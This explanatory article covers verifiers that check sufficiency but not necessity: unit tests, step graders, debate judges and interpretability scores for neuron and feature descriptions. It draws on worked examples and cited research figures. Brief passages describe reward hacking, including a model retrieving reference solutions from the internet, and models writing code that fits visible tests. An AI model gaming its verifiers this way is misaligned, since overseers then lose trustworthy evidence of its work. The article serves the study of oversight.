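# Verifiers That Check Sufficiency but Not Necessity: Interpretability Scores, Unit Tests, Step Graders and Debate Judges

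## What does a partial verifier check, and what does it leave unchecked?

Many methods for training and overseeing AI systems depend on a verifier, which is a program, model or person that accepts, rejects or scores an output. For example, developers run a model's code against tests, grade its reasoning step by step, and score explanations of what happens inside it. Many of these verifiers are partial, meaning they can confirm that an output works on the cases they examine, but not that it is complete or that it avoids claiming too much. This limit matters for AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems do what people intend, because developers use the verdicts to train models and as evidence that a model can be trusted.

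### A function that passes its tests

Suppose a programmer asks a model for a function that returns the largest number in a list, and gets this:

```
def largest(numbers):
    best = 0
    for n in numbers:
        if n > best:
            best = n
    return best
```

The programmer tries three lists, and the function returns the correct answer for each: 3 for [1, 2, 3], 8 for [8, 5], and 6 for [4, 4, 6]. But for [−3, −1, −2] it returns 0, which is not in the list, because no negative number is greater than the starting value. A correct version would start from the first number in the list.

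Published tests can have the same gap. The software company MacPaw hosts a Swift version of this exercise from HumanEval, a standard set of programming problems. The largest numbers in the page's two test lists are 3 and 124, so the faulty function would pass both tests. One of the lists includes three negative numbers, but the bug appears only when every number in a list is negative.

The function has *sufficiency* on the three lists, meaning that what the model presented is enough to produce the right result on the cases checked. Since the tests accept a wrong program, the verdict is a *false positive*. If the programmer had mistyped a test so that it required 4 for [1, 2, 3], the tests would have rejected a correct function, which is a *false negative*.

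The bug is an *omission*, because the function lacks the proper starting value that the claim needs to be true. "This returns the largest number in any list" is also an *overbroad claim*, since it holds only for lists with at least one number that is zero or higher. A claim can also be overbroad because it includes unnecessary parts. If the model had sorted the list before the loop and presented the sort as essential, that claim would be overbroad, since the function would give the same answers without the sort.

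*Recall* is the share of what is there that a claim covers, so omissions lower it. *Precision* is the share of the claim that holds, so claiming too much lowers it. A correct function needs a comparison that keeps the larger number and a starting value taken from the list. The function above has only the comparison, so its recall is one half. If the claim covers three lists of positive numbers and three of negative numbers, it holds for three of the six, so its precision is also one half. Both figures depend on how one counts requirements and lists, which is a problem outside toy cases.

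A *necessity test* removes or changes all or part of what the model presented to see whether the result changes. If we delete the comparison, so that the loop simply keeps the latest number, the test on [8, 5] fails. But if we change the starting value from 0 to −50 or 1, all three tests still pass. Only a starting value above 3 would make a test fail. A verifier's *coverage* is the share of possible errors or inputs that it would react to. These tests therefore have low coverage of the one line that contains the bug, which sets the starting value to 0. Mutation testing uses changes like these to measure coverage.

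### The same errors without code

*Grading the Graders* (Yin, 2026) reports a case from an AI system for mathematics. The system had to find the values of a parameter *a* that solve a problem. It answered 2, but the full answer was 0 and 2, so precision was perfect and recall was one half. The verifier substituted 2 into the problem, found that it worked, and passed the answer. It did not test 0 because the system had not proposed it. Checking 2 more carefully would not have helped, but a different check did help by solving for the whole set of solutions and comparing it with the answer.

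The reasons people or models give for decisions provide an equally clear example of overclaiming. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026) uses programs that allow or block a request based on ten features, such as the user's role and record of past violations. It defines a set of features as sufficient if fixing them at their current values guarantees the same decision, whatever values the other features take. A minimal sufficient reason is a sufficient set that would become insufficient if any feature were removed.

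Suppose a program blocks a request because the user has past violations, and no other rule would have blocked it. That feature alone is sufficient to guarantee the block, so any list that includes it is also sufficient, even a list of all ten features. A verifier that checks only sufficiency will therefore give the full list a perfect score, although its precision is one in ten.

### Two meanings of "necessary" and "sufficient"

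"Necessary" and "sufficient" are easy to confuse here. Passing a correct test is a *necessary* condition of being correct, since any function that returns the largest number in a list returns 3 for [1, 2, 3]. The mistake is to treat passing as *sufficient*. *Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards* (Xu, He and colleagues, 2026) describes public unit tests, the ones that come with a programming problem, in these terms.

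In interpretability, the study of a model's internal workings, "sufficient" and "necessary" describe parts of a model rather than evidence about it. In a common experiment called activation patching, a researcher runs the model on two prompts and copies some internal activity from one run into the other. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) illustrates this with the prompts "The Colosseum is in" and "The Louvre is in". If copying a component's activity from the Colosseum run into the Louvre run brings back the answer "Rome", that activity is sufficient to restore the behaviour. If overwriting the component in the Colosseum run destroys the answer, it is necessary to maintain the behaviour.

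A component can be necessary for a behaviour without being sufficient, or sufficient without being necessary. If the behaviour needs both component A and component B, damaging A alone breaks it, but restoring A alone doesn't bring it back. If either component is enough, restoring A alone works, and damaging A alone changes nothing because B still produces the behaviour.

So a programmer who says that tests are "necessary but not sufficient" and an interpretability researcher who says that a circuit is "sufficient but perhaps not necessary" are making much the same complaint. Both object that someone saw a thing work on the cases examined and concluded more than that. From here on, sufficiency and necessity describe the thing being checked, as they do in interpretability.

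Computer scientists also describe verifiers as sound or complete. *Propose, Solve, Verify* (2025) calls a verifier *sound* if every program it accepts is acceptable, and *complete* if it accepts every acceptable program. If *Z* is the set of programs that pass and *Y* is the set of acceptable ones, soundness means *Z* ⊆ *Y* and completeness means *Y* ⊆ *Z*. The three tests on `largest` are complete, because every correct function passes them, but unsound, because the faulty one passes too. Verus, a tool that requires a proof that a program meets its written specification, is sound with respect to that specification but incomplete, because it rejects some acceptable programs.

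A false positive is a soundness error, and a false negative is a completeness error. *Verify to Amplify* (Balcan, Blum and colleagues, 2026) uses the terms this way for models that grade reasoning. In the theory of interactive proofs, a verifier puts random challenges to a prover, and the soundness bound must hold even when the prover chooses its strategy adversarially (*Interactive Proofs as a Unified Framework*, 2026). This is a stronger requirement than a low error rate on ordinary outputs, and few test suites come with a guarantee that they meet it.

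"Completeness" also has a second meaning, which applies to accounts rather than verifiers. *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022), a study of one behaviour in the language model GPT-2 small, calls an account of a mechanism complete when it includes every component the model uses. Yin similarly uses the word to mean that no solution is missing. A verifier that is complete in the first sense can therefore accept an account that is incomplete in the second. *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (2024) lists completeness as one of three criteria, alongside faithfulness (the components alone perform about as well as the full model) and minimality (all of them are necessary). In the vocabulary above, faithfulness is sufficiency, failures of completeness are omissions, and failures of minimality are a form of overclaiming.

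### Taking away the whole, and taking away a part

A sufficiency check keeps what somebody presented and tests whether the right result appears. Revealing either kind of error requires removing something, which the check never does.

*ERASER* (DeYoung, Jain and colleagues, 2019), a benchmark for models that highlight the words behind their predictions, scores those highlights in two ways. The sufficiency score is the drop in the model's confidence when it is given only the highlighted words. The comprehensiveness score, which *Evaluating and Characterizing Human Rationales* (2020) equates with necessity, is the drop when it is given everything except those words. In an invented example, a classifier is 90% confident that a film review is positive. Given only the highlighted words, it is 88% confident, so they suffice. With those words deleted, it is still 86% confident, so the highlights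 omit other evidence in the review that supports the prediction.

Next, go back to the highlighted words and delete a single phrase from them. If confidence stays at 88%, that phrase was padding.

A verifier that never removes anything lets through both omissions and overbroad claims. If the result survives when everything the account names is removed, the account omitted something, and if it survives when only one part is removed, the result didn't need that part.

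The rule needs care when a system has backups. *Interpretability in the Wild* imagines a model with two identical circuits, each able to do the task alone. An account that names only one of them reproduces the behaviour perfectly, but the omission shows up when that circuit is removed from the full model and the behaviour survives. If an account correctly names both, removing either one alone changes nothing, so each can wrongly seem unnecessary. A part passes the paper's minimality test if there is some set of other components whose removal makes the part matter. Both circuits pass, because each becomes indispensable once the other is removed.

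Programs need a different approach. The tests for `largest` leave out some inputs, and deleting code won't produce the wrong answer on [−3, −1, −2]. Someone has to run the function on that list or a similar one. If every test still passes after a line is changed, either the line is unnecessary or, as with the starting value in `largest`, the tests are too weak to show that it matters.

### Four settings

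The pattern recurs in four kinds of check. In interpretability, researchers score explanations of a model's internals. An explanation can describe a *feature*, a direction in the model's internal activity that is supposed to represent one concept. Researchers often find features with an auxiliary network called a sparse autoencoder. An explanation can also identify a *circuit*, a subset of components and connections that supposedly carries out one behaviour. Other explanations come from a *natural language autoencoder* (NLA), a pair of models. The first describes an activation (the studied model's internal state at some point) in words, and the second rebuilds the activation from those words.

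Unit tests, the usual check for code, compare a program's outputs with expected ones. *Process reward models* score each step of a chain of reasoning, not only the final answer. In *debate*, AI systems argue opposing sides before a weaker judge.

| Setting | What somebody submits | What the verifier checks | What can be missing | What can be overclaimed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explanation scores | A description of a feature or activation, or a circuit | Whether it predicts the activity, rebuilds the activation or reproduces the behaviour | Other inputs that activate the feature; backup components | A description wider than the feature; details or components that do no work |
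| Unit tests | A program | Outputs on the chosen inputs | Correct handling of all other inputs | "Works in general"; code that does nothing useful |
| Step graders | A chain of reasoning | Whether each step follows from the earlier ones | A case nobody considered; a step that would advance the solution | A conclusion stronger than the steps support; idle steps |
| Debate judges | Arguments for opposing sides | Which side makes the better case | A consideration that neither side raises | A claim that the opponent leaves unchallenged |

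The row on step graders has a formal counterpart in Balcan and colleagues' definition of a valid reasoning trace. They note that the definition does not require a trace to make progress towards solving the problem, so a series of true statements that don't help solve it would qualify.

People settle for partial checks because full ones are harder to do. According to *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026), checking the whole claim exposes more errors but may take more attention or expertise than the reviewer has, while a local check is easier but exposes only the errors it covers.

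### From checking to selecting and training

An occasional false positive does limited harm when a person only reads the verdicts, but more when a developer uses them to select outputs or train a model. In *best-of-N selection*, the developer samples N outputs and keeps the one with the highest score. This leaves the model unchanged, but a larger N makes it more likely that the samples include a wrong output with a high score. Arunkumar and colleagues measure this risk as selection error, the probability that a verifier scores the worse of two texts higher, with ties counting one half.

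*Reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards* (RLVR) trains a model by trial and error, using a program's check of each output as the reward. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of verifier errors, describes the usual procedure, in which the model writes a group of answers to one problem, the verifier gives each a 1 or a 0, and the training algorithm compares each reward with the group's average. The algorithm then makes answers above the average more likely and the others less likely. A program that wrongly starts its maximum at 0 but passes the tests is reinforced as much as a correct one. Gupta and Joshi observe that the algorithm amplifies whatever the verifier accepts, including false positives.

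*Reward hacking* occurs when the measured reward rises while the true objective stays flat or gets worse. *The Verification Horizon* (Qwen Team, 2026) treats it as a special case of the false positive. An ordinary false positive comes from a deficiency in the tests, such as thin coverage. In a hack, according to the team, the model actively exploits a leak, for instance by retrieving the reference solution from the internet.

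### A pattern without a standard name

No single term covers the whole pattern. Yin's "completeness blind spot" covers omissions. Arunkumar and colleagues call a verifier "optimistic" when it scores explanations above their true value on average. The closest term is *one-sided verifiability*, which Xu and colleagues use for settings where a rejection is reliable evidence of failure but an acceptance means only that the checks found no violation.

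Two numbers describe a partial verifier's performance: the share of rejected answers that are wrong, which should be high, and the share of accepted answers that are wrong, which remains substantial. With public unit tests, every rejected program is wrong by construction. Among the accepted programs written by Qwen3-4B, a small open model, 20.7% were wrong on the CodeContests problem set and 64.5% on TACO.

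The TACO tests caught 87.9% of wrong programs, only slightly less than the 91.3% caught on CodeContests. Accepted programs were wrong more often on TACO mostly because the model was right less often there. Judging by the reported figures, it was right on roughly one program in sixteen on TACO and one in four on CodeContests. When correct programs are rare, even a low false positive rate means that many of the accepted programs are wrong. A verifier's false positive rate is therefore not enough to determine how far to trust an acceptance. Xu and colleagues respond by training on the rejections alone.

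Nie, Ye and colleagues (2026) use a similar name for a different aim in *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review*. They want to save experts' time without losing rare valid solutions, so they cap the share of valid solutions that a verifier may reject, then make the verifier reject as many invalid ones as possible.

A partial verifier can wrongly reject as well as wrongly accept. Gupta and Joshi cite a language-model verifier with 33.6% false positives and 16.2% false negatives on MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems. A rule-based checker had no false positives and 10.4% false negatives on the same problems, so on that evidence it is sound for the claim that the final answer is right. It is only partial for the claim that the reasoning is valid, because a correct answer that the model reached through flawed steps then counts as a false positive.

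## How much does passing a finite number of checks show?

`largest` passed three tests despite its bug. A short calculation shows how faulty code could still be after passing any given number of tests, but it assumes conditions that real test suites seldom meet.

### The bound from *n* passes

Suppose a program fails on a share *p* of the inputs that matter. A test on one randomly drawn input passes with probability 1 − *p*, so *n* independent tests all pass with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. By convention, statisticians rule out every *p* that would make this probability less than 5%. The largest failure rate they can't rule out therefore solves (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05.

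Taking logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*. After *n* passes and no failures, then, the failure rate is at most about 3/*n*, with 95% confidence. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommend the same formula to surgeons who report no complications in a series of more than 30 patients.

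With 100 passes the bound is 3%. With three passes the formula is inaccurate and gives 100%, while the exact bound is 63%. Three passes are very weak evidence, since even a program that fails on 60% of inputs will pass three random tests about 6% of the time. Both test counts are realistic. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (Zhang, 2026) reports an average of 3.1 tests per task in MBPP, a standard set of simple programming problems, and 105.4 in its extended version, MBPP+.

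Strict targets require far more tests. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) cites a target of one failure per 10,000 demands for the safety protection system at Sizewell B, a British nuclear power plant. For 99% confidence, the 3 in the formula becomes 4.6, so showing that the system meets this target takes about 46,000 tests without a failure.

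The bound also only limits how often a program fails, so a program can meet it and still be incorrect. If one list in a thousand contains only negative numbers, `largest` has a 90% chance of passing 100 random tests. It would then be true that `largest` fails on at most 3% of lists, even though it doesn't work on every list.

### Where the bound breaks down

The derivation assumes that testers draw inputs at random from the distribution the program will meet in use, which engineers call the operational profile. Walkinshaw, Foster and colleagues (2024), in *Bounding Random Test Set Size with Computational Learning Theory*, say that conclusions about reliability hold only if this profile is accurate. People who write tests by hand tend to pick typical cases instead. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, describe a task that asks for the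 positive numbers in a list. One model's solution wrongly converted decimals to integers, and it passed because the basic tests contained only integers. Adding a thousand more integer lists would have brought 3/*n* below 0.003 without exposing the bug.

Tests also may not be independent. Salako and Zhao (2022) point out in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* that an autonomous vehicle may make a string of mistakes when driving conditions suddenly change. A long run without mistakes may likewise come from one easy stretch of road, which would make it much weaker evidence than the same number of miles on varied roads. Salako and Zhao find that an assessor who doubts that the tests are independent and starts with too little confidence in the system can become less confident after a long run of successes.

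The other condition is that nobody picked the program because it passed. Suppose every candidate fails on half of all inputs. Each has a one-in-eight chance of passing three random tests, so among 20 independent candidates there is a 93% chance that at least one passes. Someone who sees only a program that passed and applies the formula for a single program will overestimate its reliability.

The bound on the failure rate can be corrected for choosing among many candidates. If *N* candidates all have failure rates above *p*, the chance that any of them passes all *n* tests is at most *N*(1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this to 0.05 gives a bound of roughly (3 + ln *N*)/*n*. For 1,000 candidates and 100 tests, the bound is about 10%, compared with 3% for a single candidate, which is a fairly mild penalty. But the correction only works if the candidates don't depend on the tests. A model that can see the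 tests can write code to fit them, and each step of training on the verdicts favours passing.

### The chance that an accepted answer is wrong

The probability that an accepted program is correct also depends on what the model submits, so even a reliable bound on failures is not enough to determine it. Suppose a model submits 1,000 programs, of which 200 are correct, and the tests accept all the correct ones and 10% of the wrong ones. The tests then accept 200 correct programs and 80 wrong ones, so about 29% of accepted programs (80/280) are wrong.

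Suppose the problem is harder and only 10 of the 1,000 programs are correct. The tests still accept all the correct programs and 10% of the 990 wrong ones, which is 99 programs, so about 91% of accepted programs are wrong. To bring that share back down to 29%, the tests would have to accept only 0.4% of wrong programs.

Suppose a share *c* of candidates is correct and all of those pass, while a share *f* of the wrong ones also passes. The share of accepted candidates that are wrong is then *f*(1 − *c*) / (*c* + *f*(1 − *c*)). A lower *c* accounts for most of the gap between TACO and CodeContests in Xu and colleagues' results.

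### Sampling until something passes

Stroebl and colleagues showed that when a model is rarely right, sampling until a program passes can raise accuracy only to a fixed limit, however much computing is used. Each new sample has the same chances as the last, so a program that passes on the fiftieth attempt is no more likely to be correct than one that passes on the first. In the example where 20% of samples are correct, 28% pass, including all the correct ones. The first program to pass is therefore correct with probability 0.20/0.28, or about 71%. On the harder problem, the limit is 9%.

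Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, gives an exact formula for the probability of submitting a correct program after drawing *N* samples. It is (*a*/*s*)(1 − (1 − *s*)ᴺ), where *s* is the probability that a sample passes and *a* the probability that it passes and is correct. In the easier example, this probability is 20% for one sample, 58% for five and 69% for ten, while the chance that at least one sample is correct reaches 89% at ten and 99% at twenty. More sampling makes it less likely that nothing passes, but it doesn't raise the share of passing programs that are correct.

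This ceiling can keep a weak model below a strong one no matter how many samples the weak model draws. Stroebl and colleagues used HumanEval's original tests as the verifier and a much larger extended suite to judge correctness. In many cases, a weaker model with unlimited samples still couldn't match a single attempt by GPT-4o, a leading model at the time.

They also counted the harm done by accepting buggy programs. When a wrong program did four times as much harm as a correct one did good, the best number of attempts was five or fewer for all four models in that experiment, even if computing was free. When the harm was large enough, the best policy was not to try at all.

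Part of the reason is that false positives became more common as attempts went on. This can happen even though each sample is a fresh draw, because problems differ in difficulty. The easy ones drop out early, when a correct program passes, and the hard ones remain. Suppose half the problems resemble the 20% example and half the 1% example. Then 46% of programs accepted on the first attempt are wrong, compared with 76% of those accepted on the eleventh, after ten rejections.

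The false positive rate also depends on which model wrote the programs. Iyengar reports that HumanEval's tests accept 1.5% of the wrong programs written by Vicuna-7B, a weak model, but 31% of those written by GPT-4o. Stroebl and colleagues found more false positives from weaker models, but they measured the share of *accepted* programs that are wrong, while Iyengar measured the share of *wrong* programs that are accepted. Both findings can hold because a stronger model makes fewer mistakes, though the ones it makes are harder to catch. If GPT-4o were right 90% of the time and Vicuna 10%, about 3% of GPT-4o's accepted programs would be wrong, compared with 12% of Vicuna's. A developer who replaces the model therefore has to measure the verifier's false positive rate again.

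### Random errors and persistent errors

Checking the same candidate again may help where more candidates do not. Whether it does depends on the kind of error.

Repeating a check helps catch wrong answers when its errors are random. For example, a judge might always accept correct answers and have a 10% chance of accepting a wrong one on each reading, independently of the others. If a developer requires the judge to accept an answer on all three of three readings, a wrong answer passes only 0.1% of the time. In the example where 20% of answers are correct, this reduces the share of accepted answers that are wrong from 29% to 0.4%.

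A verifier with a persistent error accepts the same wrong answer every time. Ordinary unit tests have this kind of error, so running them three times leaves the figure at 29%. Zhang stresses that when tests are used as rewards, random errors tend to average out over training, but a persistent error keeps rewarding the same wrong program.

Language-model judges fall in between. Iyengar models this by giving each candidate its own probability of acceptance. If most wrong answers have a probability below one half, a majority vote over many calls will reject them, but if many are above one half, the vote makes those more likely to be accepted.

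Replacing one call to a random judge with a majority vote over nine calls barely changed overall success on MATH-500 but helped on GPQA, a set of hard science questions. On MATH-500, at least six of eight judges accepted a third of the wrong answers, and the majority vote raised the acceptance of wrong answers from 50.7% to 53.4% and of correct ones from 93.1% to 95.5%. On GPQA, it cut the acceptance of wrong answers by a quarter and raised the share of questions with a correct submission by 1.2 percentage points with four samples per question and by 4.8 with 64.

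Omissions tend to produce errors that persist when the check is repeated. In Yin's example, the verifier would pass the incomplete answer every time. Reducing such errors requires new inputs or a necessity test.

### The price of never accepting an error

A stricter verifier can avoid false positives, but it rejects more correct answers. Iyengar gives an example from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark in which AI agents try to fix real software issues. With one attempt per issue, filtering the fixes through a language-model verifier lowered the share of issues resolved from 32.5% to 25.1%. The verifier rejected some correct fixes, and there was no second attempt to replace them.

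Balcan and colleagues work out the downside of forbidding all false acceptances while a verifier is still learning. The learner starts with a finite set *H* of possible verifiers, one of which is correct. For each chain of reasoning, it gives a verdict, is told the correct verdict, and discards every verifier that disagreed with it. The chains can arrive in the worst possible order.

If both kinds of mistake are allowed, the learner can follow the majority of the remaining verifiers. Whenever it errs, at least half of them were wrong and drop out, so it makes at most log₂|*H*| mistakes, or ten if there are 1,024 possible verifiers.

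If the learner must never accept a bad chain, it can accept a chain only when every remaining verifier accepts it. Every mistake is then a wrong rejection, which may eliminate only one verifier, so the learner can make up to |*H*| − 1 mistakes, or 1,023 when |*H*| = 1,024. This worst case arises when each verifier rejects exactly one chain and no two reject the same one. Any chain the learner hasn't seen might be the bad one, so it has to reject each new chain until only one verifier is left.

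In that case, allowing one false acceptance reduces the total to one mistake, because the learner can accept everything until it is wrong once, and that mistake identifies the bad chain. The reduction can be smaller for other sets of verifiers. The general bound for 1,024 verifiers falls from 1,023 mistakes to 44 if one false acceptance is allowed, and to 18 if two are.

Sometimes a verifier can avoid false acceptances without making extra mistakes. Balcan and colleagues consider a puzzle in which a farmer ferries items across a river, and the verifier has to learn which moves are legal. It can keep a list of moves it knows to be legal and accept only solutions that use them. Each wrong rejection adds at least one move to the list. Ten uncertain moves give 1,024 possible rulebooks, as before, but the verifier makes at most ten mistakes, all of them wrong rejections. Each correct solution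 it rejects rules out at least half of the remaining rulebooks, whereas in the worst case above each correct solution rules out only one possibility.

Wrong rejections matter less when the system can try again. Balcan and colleagues build a system that resamples each step until the verifier accepts it, and answers "I don't know" if nothing passes in time. If the verifier never accepts an error, the system never outputs an incorrect chain, though wrong rejections may make it abstain more often. The guarantee assumes that the right verifier is in *H* and that the labels are correct. It also covers only what the labels measure, which may not include progress towards a solution.

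## When a description of a neuron scores well, what can still be wrong with it?

A large language model has far more neurons and features than people can inspect, so researchers use other language models to describe them and score each description by how well it predicts when the neuron or feature is active. A good score means the description predicts activity well on the texts tested. The description may still be too broad or too narrow, and it may fit many other features equally well.

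### How a model describes a neuron

Bills, Cammarata and colleagues introduced the usual procedure in *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (2023), which used GPT-4 to describe neurons in GPT-2, a much smaller model. It has four steps:

1. Run the studied model on a large body of text and record where the neuron is active.
2. Show some of the activating texts to an explainer model, which writes a short description, such as "days of the week".
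3. Give the description to a simulator model, along with texts but not their activations. The simulator predicts how active the neuron will be on each token (a word or part of a word).
4. Calculate the correlation between the predicted and real activations. A score of 1 means that they rise and fall in exact proportion, and a score near 0 means that they are unrelated.

This is *simulation scoring*. Most neurons are inactive on most text, so a small random sample might contain no activations. Bills and colleagues therefore used *top-and-random sampling*, calculating each score from five texts that contained the neuron's strongest activations and five random texts.

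Most scores were low. The average in one layer was 0.147, according to Bau Lab's *Automated Interpretability*, a summary of the study. The few high scores matter more here because researchers would be inclined to trust them.

### Why "stop" scores well for "don't stop"

*Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2024) describes a neuron that was active at the end of the phrases "don't stop" and "can't stop", but a description that covered every "stop" also scored well.

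The five top texts all contain one of the two phrases, so the simulator correctly predicts activity at "stop". The five random texts probably don't contain the word, so it also correctly predicts no activity there. A text about a bus stop would expose the error, but the sample is unlikely to include one. The description is overbroad, with high recall and low precision.

Huang, Geiger and colleagues calculate the odds for a similar case in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023). Suppose a neuron is active only on "2000", but its description is "the years 2000 and 2001". If one text in 1,000 contains "2001", the chance that at least one of five random texts contains it is 1 − 0.999⁵, or about 0.5%. The description will almost always get a perfect score, although half of it is false. By the calculation used earlier for programs, five random passes rule out only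 error rates above 45%.

Gao and colleagues add that this kind of failure gets worse as sparse autoencoders (SAEs) grow, because their features become rarer and more specific.

### A neuron for pets

Oikarinen, Yan and Weng illustrate the two kinds of error with a toy example in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025). An image model has a neuron that is active only on pets. The test set has six images, showing two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo, so the neuron is active on three. Overlap, also called intersection over union, is the number of images that both activate the neuron and fit the description, divided by the number that do at least one of the two.

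| Description | Recall | Precision | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 0.67 | 1 | 0.67 |
| Cat | 0.33 | 1 | 0.33 |
| Pet | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Animal | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Suppose the correct description of a neuron is "pet". "Animal" has the same perfect recall, because it also covers every image that activates the neuron. "Dog" and "cat" are too narrow, but they match "pet" on precision because they cover only images that activate the neuron. Of the three measures, only overlap scores "pet" above all the other descriptions.

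Researchers often show people the images that activate a neuron most strongly and ask whether the description fits. Oikarinen and colleagues prove that this test measures only recall, so "animal" would get a perfect score for a neuron that responds to only one kind of animal.

### Testing the scores themselves

Oikarinen and colleagues devised two tests for scores. As in mutation testing, they damage a correct answer and see whether the score changes. They start with a neuron's correct concept and a label for each input, which is 1 if the concept is present and 0 if it isn't.

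The *Missing Labels test* imitates a description that is too narrow by changing each 1 to 0 with probability one half. The *Extra Labels test* imitates one that is too broad by changing randomly chosen 0s to 1s until the expected number of 1s has doubled. Either change should lower the score. After rescaling all scores to run from 0 to 1, the researchers measured the share of neurons whose score fell by more than 0.001. A scoring method passed if this share exceeded 90% in each test, for both real neurons from vision and language models and simulated neurons that matched their concepts perfectly.

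Five of 18 scores passed: correlation, cosine similarity, overlap, F1 (the harmonic mean of precision and recall) and the area under the precision-recall curve. The table gives results for real neurons.

| Score | Falls when labels are missing | Falls when labels are added | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | 98.7% | 0.0% | Fails |
| Precision | 45.7% | 99.8% | Fails |
| Accuracy | 23.8% | 70.4% | Fails |
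| Balanced accuracy | 98.7% | 53.7% | Fails |
| Correlation, top-and-random sampling | 87.8% | 60.3% | Fails |
| Correlation, uniform sampling | 99.4% | 99.9% | Passes |
| F1 | 93.7% | 99.8% | Passes |
| Overlap | 93.6% | 99.8% | Passes |

Most of the failures come from neurons that are rarely active. Suppose a neuron is active on 5 of 10,000 texts, and a description covers those five and five others. The description's precision is 0.5 and its F1 is 0.67. But its accuracy, the share of texts it classifies correctly, is 99.95%, because it correctly excludes the other 9,990 texts. Balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on texts where the neuron is active and on texts where it is inactive, falls even less. Both drops are too small to count in the test.

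Correlation falls from 1 to about 0.71 in this example if the researcher uses all 10,000 texts. With top-and-random sampling, the result depends on whether the sample includes one of the five wrongly covered texts, and a random draw of 25 has only about a 1% chance of including one. The same formula can pass or fail depending on how the researcher chooses the texts.

Oikarinen and colleagues got essentially the same results when they replaced the random label changes, which are artificial, with real broader categories. They also used neurons whose function they knew to measure how well each score ranked correct descriptions above incorrect ones. Correlation scored 0.88 out of 1 with uniform sampling and 0.66 with top-and-random sampling. They describe passing the two tests as necessary but not sufficient for a reliable score.

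### What high-scoring descriptions get wrong

Huang and colleagues tested how much this matters in practice. They sampled 300 of the roughly 1,700 GPT-2 XL neurons whose descriptions scored at least 0.8, a group that makes up the top 0.6% of neurons by score. To measure precision, they had GPT-3.5 list 20 words or phrases that fit each description and put them into sentences, then checked whether the neuron was active. To measure recall, they searched a large corpus for texts that activated the neuron and had GPT-3.5 judge whether the description covered them.

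Average precision was 0.64, average recall 0.50 and average F1 0.56. The "days of the week" neuron, for example, was active on "Wednesday" in one sentence but not on "Thursday" in another, and was also active in a sentence about Philadelphia and the Declaration of Independence. Within this group, neurons with higher original scores did not have higher F1, but the original scores were all between 0.8 and 1, and a correlation would be hard to detect in such a narrow range.

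Overbroad descriptions explain the low precision but not the low recall. A likely cause of the low recall is that the top texts show only a neuron's strongest activations, so a description can omit whatever activates the neuron more weakly and still score well.

*Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo, Mallen and colleagues, 2025) reports this effect in SAE features. When the explainer saw only the strongest activations, its descriptions were concise and rarely matched inactive texts, but they missed many weaker activations. When it saw examples from the whole range, its descriptions covered more of the weaker activations but were sometimes too broad to be informative. The researchers saw this difference only because they tested each description on ten texts from every tenth of the activation range, not just on the strongest activations.

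Descriptions can also be too narrow when the examples they are based on are too alike. In *Towards Interpreting Any Residual Stream Direction by Scaling Activation Inversion* (2026), De Schamphelaere, Vazquez and colleagues trained a model to write texts that strongly activate a given direction. With eight attempts per feature, it activated 89% of the SAE features they tried. Each successful text was sufficient to activate its feature, but the texts lacked variety. Descriptions based on them covered only 38% of the other texts that activated the feature, compared with 71% for descriptions based on ordinary web text.

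### Detection and fuzzing

Paulo and colleagues also proposed scores that are cheaper than simulation. In *detection scoring*, a model reads the description and decides whether each text activates the feature. In *fuzzing*, the researchers mark some tokens in each text, and the model decides whether the marked tokens fit the description. They estimated that scoring 100,000 features on 100 texts each with Llama 70B would cost $588 for detection and $676 for fuzzing. Simulation would cost $3,600 to $18,700, depending on the method.

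Detection includes inactive texts, so it can in principle catch overbroad descriptions. But random inactive texts seldom contain "stop", so the "stop" description would usually pass again. With equal numbers of active and inactive texts, the share of correct verdicts equals balanced accuracy, which fails the Extra Labels test.

A judge can also do well at fuzzing just by counting the marked tokens, as Chen shows in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (2026). In the fuzzing results for GPT-2 small features on Neuronpedia, a public website, the software that prepared the texts marked an average of 3.6 tokens in inactive texts and 1.9 in active ones. Chen wrote a rule that uses only the number of marks. It achieved a balanced accuracy of 0.969, compared with 0.838 for the language models that had read both the description and the text.

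That rule used advance information about how many marks the inactive texts had. A version without this information still beat the language models on 500 new features, by 0.902 to 0.844. Chen found no sign that the language models were counting marks, and removing the clue did not change the average score of the one model Chen retested. The published rankings may therefore be right. But a score of 0.84 is weak evidence for a description if a rule that doesn't use the description can score higher. Chen recommends reporting the best such rule next to every score, and checking that the score drops when the scorer is given another feature's description.

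### One description for many features

A description can have perfect precision and recall and still fail to identify its feature, because other features can share that description. In *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability* (2026), McCann calls this *descriptive collision* and measures it in labels that experts wrote by hand for 722 features of two small models. The features had only 235 different labels, and 82.1% of them shared a label with at least one other feature. The label "plural nouns" applied to 101 features. On average, knowing a feature's label leaves as much uncertainty about which feature it is as a choice among about seven equally likely features.

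Some of this may be harmless, since a model can represent the same concept in several layers. But the experts' notes record differences that the labels leave out. For example, the notes describe some "plural nouns" features as active in algebra or scientific contexts, so that label is too broad for them.

Detection scoring doesn't show whether two features share a description, because it tests the description against the activity of only one feature. Two features with the same description that are active on the same test texts get the same score, even if they behave differently elsewhere. A researcher who then writes that a model "uses its plural-noun feature" is claiming to have identified one feature when the description fits many.

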